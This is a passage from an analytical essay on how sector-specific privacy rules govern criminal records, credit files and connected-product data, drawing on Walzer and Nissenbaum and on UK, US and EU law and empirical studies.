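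American sector rules can be precise. Nissenbaum reports that an analysis of the HIPAA and Gramm-Leach-Bliley privacy rules found all five of her parameters in them. She describes one HIPAA rule under which a provider may disclose psychotherapy notes to the patient only with the psychiatrist's prior approval. The patient is both the recipient and the data subject, yet the transmission principle is someone else's consent. A general default seems unlikely to produce that rule.

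The American system sets its boundaries by type of institution, although it may look like Walzer's spheres written into law. A statute can therefore be specific to a sector and still fail to protect the corresponding sphere. HIPAA, for example, covers a heart rate in a cardiologist's file but generally not the same heart rate in a fitness app, even though the number means the same thing to the person.

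To decide whether a case needs its own principle, one can ask who wants the record and on what ground, such as need, a bargain, suspicion of a crime or a public task. One can then ask which transfer should be barred, and whether the default alone would have barred it. The last question can be answered only if the default is fixed, because a vague default can be read to allow or bar anything. A reasonable version, close to the OECD's, lets an organisation use personal data for the purposes it stated and for compatible ones, and only as far as those purposes require. Any other use needs the data subject's consent or the authority of law. If every statute counts as authority, no sector statute can conflict with the default, so it is more useful to ask what the default would have allowed without the statute.

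In the earlier example of the bank and the blood test, a lender relies on a bargain to request a result that the hospital produced to treat the driver. The default bars the transfer if she has not consented. If she signed a waiver with her mortgage papers, the default allows the transfer, and only a special rule about health data would stop it.

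## Criminal records seen by employers and the public

Suppose the driver from the crash admits drink-driving, and a judge fines her and bans her from driving for a year. More people will want to see this conviction than wanted to see her blood test, including any judge who sentences her in future, a coach company, a nursery where she applies for a job and perhaps a neighbour. The bank and the police had to justify looking at the blood test. It is harder to say who has to justify what with a conviction, because criminal justice itself gives conflicting reasons. Courts have to work in the open, so perhaps anyone should be allowed to see the conviction, but offenders should suffer only the punishment they deserve, so perhaps nobody should see it after some years.

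### Open courts and punishments that end

Open trials let the public check how the state uses its power to punish. A court that convicted people in secret could jail an innocent person without anyone finding out. Names matter for this while a case is fresh, but most checks on the courts require records of many cases and seldom depend on names. A reporter who suspects that local judges punish poor drunk drivers more harshly than rich ones needs several hundred case files. Someone who searches for one driver by name wants to know about the driver, not the judge. Open justice is a good reason to give the reporter those files, but a weaker reason to let the public search records by name, especially ten years after a case.

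In *Spheres of Justice*, Walzer discusses punishment in the chapter on recognition, alongside prizes and public honours. He saw punishment as the opposite of an honour. It marks someone as a wrongdoer, and this stigma distinguishes a fine from a tax. He thought that dishonour, like honour, should go to people who deserve it, so a court must first establish that the person committed the act. He distinguished punishment from ostracism, by which the Athenians could vote to exile a man without accusing him of anything, and from preventive detention, which confines people for what they might do later.

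If dishonour is part of what a court imposes, it should be proportionate to the offence, like the rest of the sentence. A judge sets a driver's fine and the length of her driving ban, but nobody decides how many employers will turn her down. *A criminal record or a clean slate* (Flinn, 2019) treats such consequences as part of the justification for keeping criminal records, because they help to deter crime. On that view, lost jobs are part of the punishment, and a legislature should regulate them as carefully as it does fines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment*, many philosophers now think of punishment as a form of communication. They could add that a small fine expresses mild blame, while a lifelong bar from teaching expresses much harsher blame that no judge intended.

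Most employers check criminal records to predict how an applicant will behave, and would deny that they are punishing anyone. This makes a background check closer to preventive detention than to a sentence, though far milder. Prediction doesn't require a trial, and it has no obvious stopping point because an old conviction may keep some slight predictive value for decades. The employer's justification for seeing a record then depends on the job, such as the need to keep children safe in a nursery, and has little to do with what the applicant deserves.

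### American court files, British certificates and a Latvian register

In the United States, anyone can generally read a criminal court's files. Background-check firms copy them and sell reports to employers and landlords. *New Research*, from the Clean Slate Initiative, which campaigns for states to seal old records automatically, notes that the firms usually get the files from county courts. Brookings' *Clean slate laws boost the economy and public safety* (2026) estimates that about one in three American adults has a criminal record. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires employers to get an applicant's written permission before buying a report, but it lets firms report convictions of any age.

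American law sometimes distinguishes a compiled record from the files behind it. In 1989, in a case brought by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the US Supreme Court let the FBI withhold a man's rap sheet, a list of arrests and convictions, although the entries came from public records. The justices thought a summary in one place was very different from papers scattered across county courthouses. Their ruling concerned requests to the federal government, so it does not stop a company from collecting the same papers and writing its own summary.

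In the United Kingdom, employers mostly learn about convictions through the person convicted. The UK Supreme Court's *In the matter of an application by Lorraine Gallagher for Judicial Review* (2019) explains the scheme. Under the Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974, most convictions become "spent" after a period that depends on the sentence and the offender's age, and the offender may then lawfully deny them when an employer asks. Ministers have listed thirteen purposes for which this right does not apply, including work with children or vulnerable adults and entry to certain professions. For these jobs the applicant requests a certificate from the Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS), or from AccessNI in Northern Ireland, and a registered body countersigns the request. An enhanced certificate can also contain local police intelligence that never led to a conviction.

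The murder of two girls by a school caretaker in Soham in 2002 shows why Parliament wanted such exceptions. Police held substantial intelligence suggesting a pattern of sexual interference with women and young girls, but the school never received it. The reason for disclosing such intelligence is to protect children, whose safety may matter more than fairness to job applicants. Disclosure cannot be justified by what applicants deserve when no court has tested the allegations against them.

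Until 2014 certificates listed every conviction and every caution (a formal police warning given instead of a prosecution). A filter then removed some old and minor convictions and cautions. Certificates still had to show serious violent and sexual offences, anything that led to custody, anything from the previous eleven years (five and a half for minors), and the whole record of anyone with more than one conviction.

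Four people challenged these rules under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. In 1999 a woman known as P, who was homeless and had undiagnosed schizophrenia, stole a sandwich and then a book worth 99p, and failed to surrender to bail. She later qualified as a teaching assistant but could not find work. Lorraine Gallagher had twice driven with her children's seatbelts wrongly fastened. At thirteen, G received two police reprimands for sexual activity with younger boys, which the police believed was consensual experimentation. G lost a library job when the police proposed to disclose the reprimands. W, who wanted to teach English to adults, had been convicted of assault after a fight on the way home from school in 1982, when he was sixteen.

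Lord Sumption, who gave the lead judgment, held that the state may disclose convictions by category without examining each case. He reasoned that only the employer knows what the job involves, that the employer answers for a bad choice, and that candidates need to know in advance what they must admit on a form. The number of applications for record checks also mattered. England and Wales handle about four million a year, and Lady Hale noted that nearly 300,000 of them turn something up. The claimants argued that employers cannot judge old convictions fairly, but Lord Sumption found the evidence for this "distinctly thin".

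The UK Supreme Court found two of the rules disproportionate. Ministers wanted the rule on multiple convictions to reveal a tendency to offend, but it ignored how serious, similar or far apart the offences were. Gallagher had several convictions from 1996 only because four people in the car were without proper seat belts. The second rule, which required disclosure of reprimands, was a mistake of principle because the police used reprimands to correct children without damaging their later lives. W lost because assault can be very serious and any system of categories produces hard cases. Lord Kerr, dissenting, would also have decided for W. According to the court's summary, he suggested linking disclosure to the nature of the job and allowing individual review in some cases, as Northern Ireland had done since 2016.

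Later evidence is less favourable to employers. Webster, a British writer on drugs and crime policy, reports a government analysis in which 47 per cent of employers cited a criminal record as a barrier to hiring people from disadvantaged groups. This stated reluctance does not show that employers misjudge risk, but it suggests that when hard cases are left to them, applicants with records are often not hired.

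The Disclosure and Barring Service's *New filtering rules* announced changes in November 2020 that removed both faults. Under the present version, *New filtering rules for DBS certificates (from 28 October 2023 onwards)* (2023), certificates always show custodial sentences, convictions for a list of specified offences, and adult cautions for those offences. Other spent adult convictions are filtered out after eleven years, adult cautions after six, and youth convictions after five and a half. The police may still add a filtered item to an enhanced certificate if they consider it relevant to the work.

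On 12 November 2026 the government opened a consultation on further reform. The Ministry of Justice's *New proposals to stop childhood crimes closing doors for life* (2026) gives the example of someone convicted of robbery at sixteen who never offended again and still loses job opportunities years later. The plan would end lifelong disclosure for some childhood convictions, but not for serious violent or sexual ones. Whether it would help a man like W depends on which violent offences ministers count as serious.

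The British filter uses both the sentence, which roughly reflects what the court thought the offender deserved, and a list of specified offences, which reflects risk to the people the applicant will work with. Lord Sumption noticed that these two measures can disagree, because a mitigating factor that earns a lighter sentence may have no bearing on how safe someone is around children.

European Union law restricts access more than either of these systems. Article 10 of the GDPR allows organisations to process data on convictions and offences only under official control, or where a law with appropriate safeguards authorises it. Only an official authority may keep a comprehensive register of convictions, so a commercial database of the American type has no obvious legal basis in the EU.

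The leading case concerned Latvia's Road Safety Directorate, which recorded drivers' penalty points for traffic offences and gave them to anyone who asked, including companies that wanted to republish them. A driver with points complained to the Latvian Constitutional Court, which referred the matter to the Court of Justice of the European Union. *Judgment in Case C-439/19 Latvijas Republikas Saeima (Penalty points)* (2021) held that the points were data on offences. Although Latvia classed the offences as administrative, the points were a punishment and could add up to a driving ban. The court accepted that road safety is a legitimate public aim but found that Latvia had not shown publication to be necessary for it, since many less intrusive methods were available. Publication could also expose drivers to social disapproval and stigma. For these reasons, the court held that drivers' rights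 outweighed public access to official documents and freedom of information, and it ruled out release for commercial reuse on the same grounds.

That judgment concerned a register of penalty points rather than court files, so it left the conflict with open justice largely unresolved. The Court of Justice of the European Union came closer to that conflict in July 2026, in a case about Lexbase, a Swedish database that charges people to search for criminal proceedings by name. A man convicted in 2011 had asked the company to erase his data. It refused, and he sued for 300,000 kronor, according to the law firm Lindahl's *The CJEU Sets Limits on Sweden's Ability to Restrict the Application* (2026). EU countries may exempt journalism from much of the GDPR, but the Court held in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-199/24* (2026) that merely putting convictions online for payment is not, in principle,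 journalism. A reporter who selects and explains cases presumably keeps the exemption.

The common default would have settled the Latvian case without Article 10. A road safety authority keeps penalty points to decide who may drive. Giving them to a driver's neighbours is a different use, which would need the driver's consent or the authority of law. The Court rejected the Latvian law on the general ground that publication was unnecessary. Article 10 made the Court's scrutiny stricter but did not add a new kind of reason for rejecting the law.

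British law is harder to derive from the default. By requesting the certificate, the applicant formally consents to everything in it, and the filter protects her from the effects of that consent. The 1974 Act also lets her deny a real conviction. No rule about purpose or accuracy would give her that right, because the conviction is true and may still be useful to an employer. The simplest explanation is that she has completed her punishment. But a legislator could reach the same rule from a general concern with harm, since offenders who find work are less likely to reoffend, which benefits everyone. Whether clearing records has these benefits is partly a factual question.

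### Expungement in Michigan

American states usually remove a conviction from the public record by expunging or sealing it. Prescott and Starr (2020), in *Expungement of Criminal Convictions*, measured the effects of expungement in Michigan, where at the time people had to petition a judge. As they explained for the Cato Institute, the state gave them complete criminal records, without names, and employment information for a large sample of people with convictions. This let them follow the same person's earnings before and after expungement.

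Only 6.5 per cent of people who qualified obtained an expungement within five years of becoming eligible. About 7 per cent of those who did were rearrested within five years, and the group's crime rates compared favourably with those of the general population. Within a year, their wages were on average over 22 per cent higher than their earlier wage trend would have predicted, mostly because unemployed people found jobs and people who had very little work found steadier or better-paid jobs.

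The crime figures are good evidence against the usual objection that expungement hides dangerous people from employers, at least for people whose petitions judges approved. They don't show that expungement prevents crime, because people who have stayed out of trouble for years and bother to petition were probably a low risk anyway. Part of the wage gain might also have come without expungement, because some people may petition just when they are about to look for better work.

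### Removing the question from job applications

A milder reform leaves the record public but delays when an employer can ask about it. "Ban the box" laws forbid asking about convictions on the application form, though most let the employer run a check later. Supporters hoped the laws would particularly help Black men, who are more likely than other Americans to have a record.

Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after ban-the-box laws took effect there in 2015. The applications were for entry-level jobs. The men had first names and surnames strongly associated with either Black or white people, and some had a felony conviction. Where the form included a question about criminal records, employers were 63 per cent more likely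 to call back applicants without a record than those with one.

Among employers that had asked about criminal records and then removed the question, white applicants received 7 per cent more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the change and 43 per cent more afterwards. (The 2016 draft gave 45 per cent, the figure that appears in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Study Finds Employer Bias Increased After 'Ban-the-Box'*.) Agan and Starr attribute the change to statistical discrimination, in which employers who could no longer see who had a conviction guessed from race.

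This is a serious problem for the view that withholding a record is always fairer, because withholding it affects more people than the employer and the applicant with a conviction. The new rule stopped Black applicants without convictions from saying so on the form. On Walzer's account of punishment, the result is perverse, because a stigma that should follow only from a verdict now falls on men whom no court has convicted. The blood test case was simpler because hiding the driver's illness from the bank did not lead it to suspect other borrowers of being ill, although a bank that cared enough about illness might start to guess too.

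The National Employment Law Project, a workers' advocacy group that supports the laws, argued that racist employers were at fault and that the government should enforce the law against them. Agan and Starr mention this option in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination*, but say such enforcement has historically been difficult. They suggest tax credits for hiring people with records as another option. They still conclude that ban the box alone works against the aim of reducing racial disparity.

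Other researchers disputed the overall effect. Washington Examiner's *Study* reports that Shoag and Veuger found that the laws helped low-skilled Black workers and probably harmed women, who are less likely to have convictions, and that Jennifer Doleac found lower employment among Black and Hispanic men without college degrees. Both studies measured employment, while Agan and Starr's field experiment measured callbacks, so it does not show how many people got jobs. It is the strongest evidence on how employers behave at the first stage of hiring, because the researchers controlled everything on the application except the law.

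Another reply is that the reform had more than one aim. According to the Collateral Consequences Resource Center's *Do ban-the-box policies increase racial discrimination in hiring?*, the early studies agreed that the laws helped people with records but also encouraged employers to rely on racial stereotypes. A legislature that cares mainly about people who have served their sentences might accept that trade-off, though it would harm innocent applicants.

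Expungement largely avoids the problem. Employers can still ask about convictions, and applicants who have never been convicted can still answer no, as can those whose convictions a judge has expunged. An employer's check becomes slightly less informative but remains useful, so employers have less reason to guess who has a record. This favours removing particular records after a fixed period over hiding all records for part of the hiring process.

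### Clearing records automatically

If expungement works but only 6.5 per cent of eligible people get it, the obvious step is for the state to clear records without a petition. Pennsylvania passed the first such "clean slate" law in 2018, and by 2020 Utah, California, New Jersey and Michigan had followed, according to a list by Prescott and Starr. New York joined them in 2023. *Clean Slate Laws* (McAuliffe, 2026), written for a background-check firm in July, described several more states as putting such laws into effect or widening them. The Clean Slate Initiative reports an estimate that nearly 90 per cent of Californians convicted between 2010 and 2021 would qualify for some automatic relief.

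Clearing criminal records has brought disappointing gains in employment so far. A 2024 working paper linked criminal records from Maryland, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Bexar County, Texas, to federal tax records. With a few exceptions, it found little evidence that clearing a record improved a person's work or earnings, as NCJA's *Erasing Criminal Records Did Not Improve Job Outcomes* reports. Gaffin's *Does Remediation of Criminal Records Raise Job Prospects?* gives a likely reason. People may have already lost a job or professional licence by the time the state clears their record, and that damage remains. Work through companies like Uber may be an exception, because they often check criminal records but not employment histories. A separate study of four states that clear records automatically also found no statistically significant effect on employment, according to CLEAR, the US Labor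 Department's evidence review service.

The Clean Slate Initiative's *New Research on the Labor Market Impacts of Clearing Non-Conviction Records* objects that the tax-record study concerned charges that had not led to convictions, and that the records were cleared around the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Both points are fair, and the first is important because a conviction probably worries employers more than a dropped charge. But the Paper Prisons Initiative, which supports clearing records, acknowledges that a growing body of research has not found the same gains from automatic clearing as for people who petitioned to have their records cleared. Brookings' April 2026 claim that sealing laws improve employment outcomes is therefore too confident for laws that seal records automatically.

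Research since 2025 has looked more closely at how the laws work for the people they are meant to help. The Clean Slate Initiative's *Unlocking the Full Promise of Clean Slate* summarises interviews by Sarah Lageson, Ericka Adams and Elsa Chen with 105 eligible people in California, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Utah. They described the cost and complexity of petitions and strongly supported automation. But people could be deterred from applying for jobs or housing because they were unsure whether the state had sealed their records, even when it had. Someone who petitions a judge knows the outcome, which may explain part of the difference between the Michigan results and the later ones. *Clean Slate Implementation* (2026), a conference presentation, describes a larger study of how far states can automate clearance without losing accuracy. The study covers nine states and includes follow-up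 interviews and two surveys of 750 eligible people each.

Sealing can also fail because copies of the record remain elsewhere. California's justice department sends its updates to the county courts, which then have to change their own files. A background-check firm that copied a file before the change may still hold the old version, so a legislature that wants sealing to work has to limit how long private firms may keep records copied from public registers.

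The employment studies weaken only one of the two justifications for sealing. A legislator who supports sealing only because it should reduce unemployment and crime has less reason to fund automatic clearing than the Michigan figures suggested. The studies don't affect the argument that a punishment should end when the sentence does, which never depended on wages. That argument does need a limit, because a legislator who accepts it will probably still want a nursery to know about an old conviction for harming a child, an exception based on the children's safety.

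## Credit files shared among lenders

Courts keep criminal records because the law requires them to, but lenders mostly build credit files by choice. They send their customers' repayment histories to a credit reference agency (a credit bureau in the United States), which sells access to other lenders. A bank that reports a reliable customer may lose that customer to a rival that reads the report. Lenders therefore had to decide which of them could see the data that others supplied, as well as what a lender could learn about an applicant. British lenders decided who could see the data by adopting a rule that is not in general data protection law.

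### Reciprocity in the United Kingdom

The British finance industry set up the Steering Committee on Reciprocity after discussions with regulators in the 1990s. Credit reference agencies write the committee's rulebook, *Principles of Reciprocity* (2018), into their contracts with clients, though it is not a statute. Its governing principle is a form of purpose limitation, under which lenders share data only to prevent over-commitment, bad debt, fraud and money laundering, and to help recover debts and trace debtors. Under a more unusual rule, a lender receives credit data at the same level as it contributes, and should contribute all the data it has at that level.

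The levels depend on how serious an account's problems are. An account is in default when the lender considers its relationship with the customer to have broken down, and delinquent when it is at least three months in arrears. Everything else counts as positive data, including balances, payments made on time and payments only a month or two late. A full subscriber reports every account, usually monthly, while a default-only subscriber reports only those in default.

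Suppose the driver from the crash applies for a £3,000 loan. She owes £4,800 on a credit card and has never missed a payment on it. She is two months behind on a car loan, and she defaulted on a store card four years ago. Lender A, a small finance company that reports only defaults, sees only the store card. Lender B reports every customer's payments and sees all three accounts. Lender A may refuse her because of the old default without knowing how well she has managed the credit card since. Lender B may refuse her because of the car loan. If she had never defaulted, Lender A would find nothing against her and could easily lend to her even though she was already struggling.

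A lender can get full access to shared credit records by contracting to report positive data, which it must start supplying within three months of first using the records. Access is set separately for each product. A firm that reports full data for its credit cards but only default data for its loans sees full data when someone applies for a card and only default data when someone applies for a loan.

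Other rules limit what Lender B can do with the data. It may look at a borrower's individual accounts when she applies. Once she is a customer, it may look at her positive data account by account only to manage arrears. For most other decisions, it has to use scores or summaries that don't reveal any one account. It may not use shared data to find new customers or to target a particular rival's customers. Some of these limits protect borrowers from being pressed to borrow more, but the rule on rivals' customers mainly protects other lenders.

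The economic reason for reciprocity, which makes access to shared credit data depend on contributing to it, is to prevent free riding. In a February 2026 consultation paper, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British lenders, explained that a firm sharing credit information bears the cost while the credit reference agency's other clients get the benefit. Without some rule, firms would share too little. Reciprocity gives each firm a reason to take part.

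The common default could not have produced this rule, because it would treat lenders A and B alike. They have the same applicant and the same purpose, and both can give her the same notice about how they will use her data. The sector seems to have a distributive principle of its own, close to the idea that people who benefit from a joint effort should do their share. But this principle only divides access among recipients. The driver, whose payments make up the file, is not a party to the principle, and it gives no reason to think she has been treated fairly. If the principle comes from the social meaning of a credit file, as Walzer would say, lenders share that meaning with each other.

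The FCA found that the committee did not effectively put consumers first, represent a range of views or act transparently. A new Credit Information Governance Body is taking over its work. Donovan, writing for a lenders' trade association in *The Credit Information Governance Body (CIGB)*, adds that the largest lenders and the agencies have historically shaped the arrangements, possibly to the disadvantage of smaller firms.

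Reciprocity also works at only one agency at a time. A lender that buys reports from Experian alone gains nothing by reporting to Equifax or TransUnion, the other two large agencies. The FCA estimated from 2024 data that firms which do not report to all three hold about 42 million regulated consumer credit agreements and mortgages, or about 19 per cent of the total. Its earlier analysis found that more than 90 per cent of credit applications involved a search at just one agency, so a lender can easily miss a debt reported only to another. Under the FCA's proposal, a firm that reports an agreement to any of the three would have to report all the information it holds on that agreement to all three, at least once a month. The consultation closed on 1 May 2026.

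The FCA considered obliging every lender to report but rejected the option, which would have brought in about 1,150 mostly small firms to cover only 2 per cent more agreements. Much of the case for reciprocity is practical, because lenders would not need access as a reward for reporting if the law compelled them all to report. Business lending has already partly moved away from the industry's own rules. According to the government's *CCDS Post Implementation Review 2024*, reciprocity governed the sharing of business credit data until a statutory scheme began, and newer banks wanted the underlying data because they could not compete using the agencies' scores alone.

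### Permissible purposes in the United States

In American law, access to a credit file depends on the purpose of the request. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 lists the circumstances in which an agency may supply a report, and U.S. Code's *Permissible purposes of consumer reports* (2020) limits them with the words "and no other". The list includes a court order, the consumer's written instructions, a credit transaction involving the consumer, insurance, employment, and a business need connected with a transaction that the consumer began. Lenders do not have to contribute data to obtain a report, so in the United States Lender A could see all three of the driver's accounts even if it had never reported any data itself.

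The main justification for access is therefore that the borrower has chosen to enter a bargain, which is how Walzer thought commerce should work. Consent to the credit check matters less than one might assume from the paperwork. Nissenbaum's mortgage applicant signed a waiver, but the Act would have let the bank see her credit report without one because she had applied for credit.

The Act generally expects the borrower to approach the lender first, but it makes one large exception. Lenders may buy lists of people who meet their criteria but have not applied, if they make each person a firm offer of credit. Consumers can opt out of these lists. The British rules forbid lenders to select new customers this way and let them use shared data only to remove bad risks from a mailing list they already have. Although the British rules are an agreement among competitors, they protect borrowers from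 unsolicited offers better than the American consumer statute does.

### People with no file

Estimates of how many people have no credit file vary widely. In 2015 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau estimated that 26 million American adults had none. It corrected its method in 2025 and put the figure for 2020 at about 7 million, or 2.7 per cent of adults, with roughly 25 million more whose files were too thin or too old for a conventional score. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority cites three British estimates. LexisNexis Risk Solutions found more than 600,000 people with no traceable record in 2021 and 1.7 million with no financial activity in the agencies' data for two years. Experian counted over 5 million people with little or no credit history in 2022, and L.E.K. Consulting counted 10.5 million in 2023. Different definitions of a thin file probably explain much of the variation.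 Those most likely to be affected include the young, recent immigrants, older people, the homeless and the long-term unemployed.

Neither country's rule on access helps people who have never borrowed. Reciprocity lets a lender see what other lenders have contributed, but they have contributed nothing about these people. The American rule lets a lender request a credit report, but these people have none. This is not informational injustice in van den Hoven's sense, because no data has moved from one sphere to another. Walzer's principle of free exchange does not give anyone a right to a loan either. The stronger complaint is that firms outside lending, such as utility companies, also use credit files, so a person who has never borrowed may have trouble with things that have little to do with borrowing.

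One remedy is to let people add to their own files. The Fintech Times' *Equifax UK and ClearScore add rental data to credit files* describes a scheme, announced in late 2026, that verifies rent payments for up to nine million British tenants through open banking, which lets customers authorise a company to read their bank transactions. A tenant who has never borrowed can then show years of regular payments. Access depends on the tenant's permission, as under the common default, and not on whether a lender has contributed anything.

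### Whether more data widens access to credit

Lenders argue that sharing more data helps borrowers too. If a lender cannot distinguish safe applicants from risky ones, it has to charge them similar rates, and the safe ones tend to go elsewhere. Borrowers also have more reason to repay if other lenders will see a default. Small lenders benefit because a new lender has to rely on shared records, while a large bank already has a lot of data on its own customers.

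The FCA accepts most of this. About half the lenders that answered its survey said they would lend more overall if they could assess applicants better, but they were predicting their own behaviour, and lenders want the data. The FCA did not quantify the extra lending. Of the adults who applied for regulated credit in the two years to May 2024, 22 per cent, or about 3.2 million, had an application declined, although some of those refusals were surely right. The British debt charity StepChange, in its *Consultation Response Credit Information Market Study Proposed approach to implementing FCA remedies*, broadly supports the proposals but asks the regulator to make sure that they bring consumers a real benefit.

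A better test comes from Chile, which in 2012 made credit bureaus stop reporting defaults for 2.8 million people, about a fifth of all adults. In *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*, Liberman, Neilson, Opazo and colleagues (2018) estimated how this changed the risk banks would assign to each borrower, then tracked lending. Borrowing rose by 11.8 per cent among people who now looked safer and fell by 6.4 per cent among those who now looked riskier because banks could no longer tell them from defaulters. Total borrowing fell by 3.5 per cent. Poorer borrowers with short credit histories and no past defaults lost the most.

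This supports the lenders' claim about the total amount of credit. It also resembles the result for ban the box, where employers who could not see criminal records treated innocent applicants worse. But borrowers do not gain equally from more data. In the earlier example, full reporting makes the driver's car loan visible and may lead a lender to refuse her the £3,000. The FCA would count that refusal as a benefit if she could not have afforded the repayments, and it may well be one, but it does not widen her access to credit.

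### Medical debt

An unpaid hospital bill can end up on a patient's credit report, usually through a debt collector. The National Consumer Law Center's *Digital Library* (2026) states that about 15 million Americans have medical debt on their credit reports and that such debts are often unplanned and unavoidable.

The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act generally forbids lenders to use medical information in deciding whether to lend, so it already contains the kind of special health rule that would keep the driver's blood test from the bank. An exception for debts allowed a lender to consider an unpaid hospital bill as it would any other unpaid bill, provided the report did not reveal the hospital or the treatment.

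In January 2025 the CFPB issued a rule to end this exception and keep medical debts out of the reports that agencies send to lenders. It estimated that the rule would remove $49 billion of debts from the files of 15 million people, raise their scores by an average of 20 points and lead to about 22,000 more mortgages a year. Credit union and credit bureau trade groups sued, and the CFPB, under new leadership, had come to agree with them by the time the case was decided. A federal judge in Texas vacated the rule in July 2025, before it took effect, on the ground that the Act expressly allows agencies to report medical debts if the reports don't identify the provider or the treatment.

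About fifteen states have passed laws banning medical debt from credit reports. In October 2025 the CFPB published its view that the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act overrides most state laws on what credit reports contain, though courts need not agree. The three national bureaus have also voluntarily stopped listing medical debts that are paid, less than a year old or under $500, but they could reverse this.

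Supporters of the rule made two arguments, which lead to different remedies. The first was that medical debts are poor evidence of how someone handles money. A 2014 CFPB study found that the credit scores then in use understated the creditworthiness of people who owed medical debts by about ten points. This argument concerns accuracy, which belongs to the common default, and lenders could address it by giving medical debts less weight. The second was that illness should not damage a person's standing as a borrower, even if an unpaid hospital bill predicts missed loan payments. This is the argument about spheres, and only it justifies deleting the debts altogether.

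Deleting medical debts from credit reports may help borrowers less than the bureau hoped. Duarte, Fonseca, Kohli and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Deleting Medical Debt from Consumer Credit Reports*, compared people with medical debts just below and just above the $500 limit that the bureaus adopted in 2023. They found that deletion had no detectable effect on credit scores, borrowing limits or the use of payday loans. Deleting larger debts may matter more, but the finding weakens the claim that removing medical bills will by itself make credit easier to get. It matters less to people who object on principle to lenders seeing hospital bills.

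### Insolvency records

German law lets people who cannot pay their debts go through insolvency and have a court discharge what remains. A notice of the discharge appears on a public website for six months. SCHUFA, the largest German credit agency, copied these notices and kept them for three years under an industry code of conduct. Two people whose debts had been discharged asked SCHUFA to erase the entries, and the dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union.

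In December 2023 the Court held that a private agency may not keep data on a debt discharge longer than the public register does. The Court reasoned that a discharge is meant to let someone re-enter economic life, that this is of existential importance to the person, and that lenders always count a record of the discharge against them. The German legislature had decided that after six months the debtor's interests outweighed the public's interest in knowing. SCHUFA had already cut its retention period to six months in March 2023, while the case was pending.

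The Court needed no special rule about credit files because it could rely on the GDPR's general test, which weighs an organisation's legitimate interests against those of the data subject. That test sets no time limit, so the Court took six months from German insolvency law, where legislators had already decided how long an insolvency should count against someone. The general test was enough to decide the case only because that limit existed, and it gives less protection where other law sets no limit. In December 2025, for example, Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused to require agencies to erase ordinary late payments as soon as the debtor has paid. SCHUFA learns of those late payments from creditors, not from a public register.

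On the same day in December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA's scores. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know how the agency had calculated her score. The Court held that producing a score is an automated decision under the GDPR if the lender draws strongly on it. The agency therefore needs a legal basis for automating the score and cannot leave all the responsibility to the bank. This rule, too, applies to any firm that scores people.

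British credit agencies copy court judgments from a public register that is often out of date. A county court judgment for an unpaid debt stays on a credit file for six years, and the court marks it as paid only if someone sends proof. The FCA reports that only about 12 per cent of judgments carry this mark, although many more people have probably paid. It proposes to make lenders tell the court when a debt is paid, since many debtors don't know they have to.

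### Credit reports in hiring

The Fair Credit Reporting Act also lets employers see credit reports. The employer must first certify to the credit agency that it is complying with the Act's conditions. As with criminal record checks, it needs the applicant's written permission and must provide a copy of the report before rejecting someone because of it. Access is based on consent, but an applicant who refuses is unlikely to get the job. About a dozen states restrict employers' use of credit reports.

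The British *Principles of Reciprocity* bar most employers from using the shared data. Certain government departments and the police may check candidates for posts that carry particular risks, but may not make credit checks part of their standard vetting. Lenders may also use the data to vet their own job applicants, up to the level that they contribute. If the driver applied to both lenders for a job as a cashier, Lender B could read her full payment history while Lender A could see only her defaults, a difference that a cashier's duties do not explain. This is close to what Walzer called dominance, since contributing data as a lender gives the firm an advantage in hiring.

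The evidence that credit reports predict how well people work is thin. Bryan and Palmer (2012), in *Do Job Applicant Credit Histories Predict Performance Appraisal Ratings or Termination Decisions?*, found that they predicted neither performance ratings nor terminations among employees in financial jobs. Bernerth, Taylor, Walker and colleagues (2012), in *An Empirical Investigation of Dispositional Antecedents and Performance-Related Outcomes of Credit Scores*, found that people with better credit scores received somewhat better performance ratings. But scores did not predict misconduct, even though fear of theft is one of the usual reasons employers check credit. Both samples were small.

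Bans on credit checks have had mixed effects. *No More Credit Score* (Clifford and Shoag, 2016) found that employment rose in the neighbourhoods with the lowest credit scores after states banned the checks. But employers asked for more education and experience instead, and Black workers did relatively worse. *Deleting a Signal* (Bartik and Nelson, 2019) also found that bans reduced the rate at which Black job-seekers found work. Bartik and Nelson attribute this to employers relying on interviews and other methods that judge Black applicants less accurately. If they are right, credit reports carry some information about workers, even though the direct studies find little.

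Damaged credit may also keep fewer people out of work than campaigners fear. *Bad Credit, No Problem?* (Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Mahoney and colleagues, 2020) followed Americans as old bankruptcies dropped off their credit reports. They borrowed considerably more afterwards, but their employment and earnings barely changed.

Lenders supply repayment data so that other lenders can judge whether someone will repay. Under the common default of purpose limitation, an employer who wanted the file for hiring would need the applicant's consent or a law allowing it, and almost everyone who needed the job would consent. A ban on using credit files in hiring therefore needs another justification, such as the view that people who have fallen behind on their debts should not also lose the chance to earn the money to repay them. That reason would apply even if credit reports predicted job performance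 fairly well, but legislators who acted on it would also have to consider how the ban affected applicants whom employers then judged by other means.

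## Data from connected products under the EU Data Act

British lenders get access to shared credit records by contributing to them, but borrowers gain no right of access by making the payments recorded there. The European Union's *Data Act* (2023) also treats contribution as a ground for access, but it includes contributions by customers. The Act covers connected products, such as cars, tractors, fitness watches and factory machines, which record data about their use or surroundings and can send it elsewhere. Most of the Act has applied since 12 September 2025.

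Suppose a farmer buys a tractor whose sensors record engine temperature, fuel use, position and soil moisture, and send the readings to the maker's server. The maker designed the sensors and wants the readings to improve its next model. The farmer paid for the tractor and loses money when it breaks down. An independent mechanic needs the engine data to repair the tractor, and a rival manufacturer wants to know how well it performs. A grain merchant would pay to learn how the harvest is going before making an offer. The state might want the soil readings during a flood, or the position log to check a tax return.

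The common default protects data subjects, but an engine temperature reading often has none, particularly if the farm is a company, so the default does little to settle who should get the reading. When readings do describe a person, such as by tracking a hired driver's movements, the GDPR also applies and prevails if it conflicts with the Data Act.

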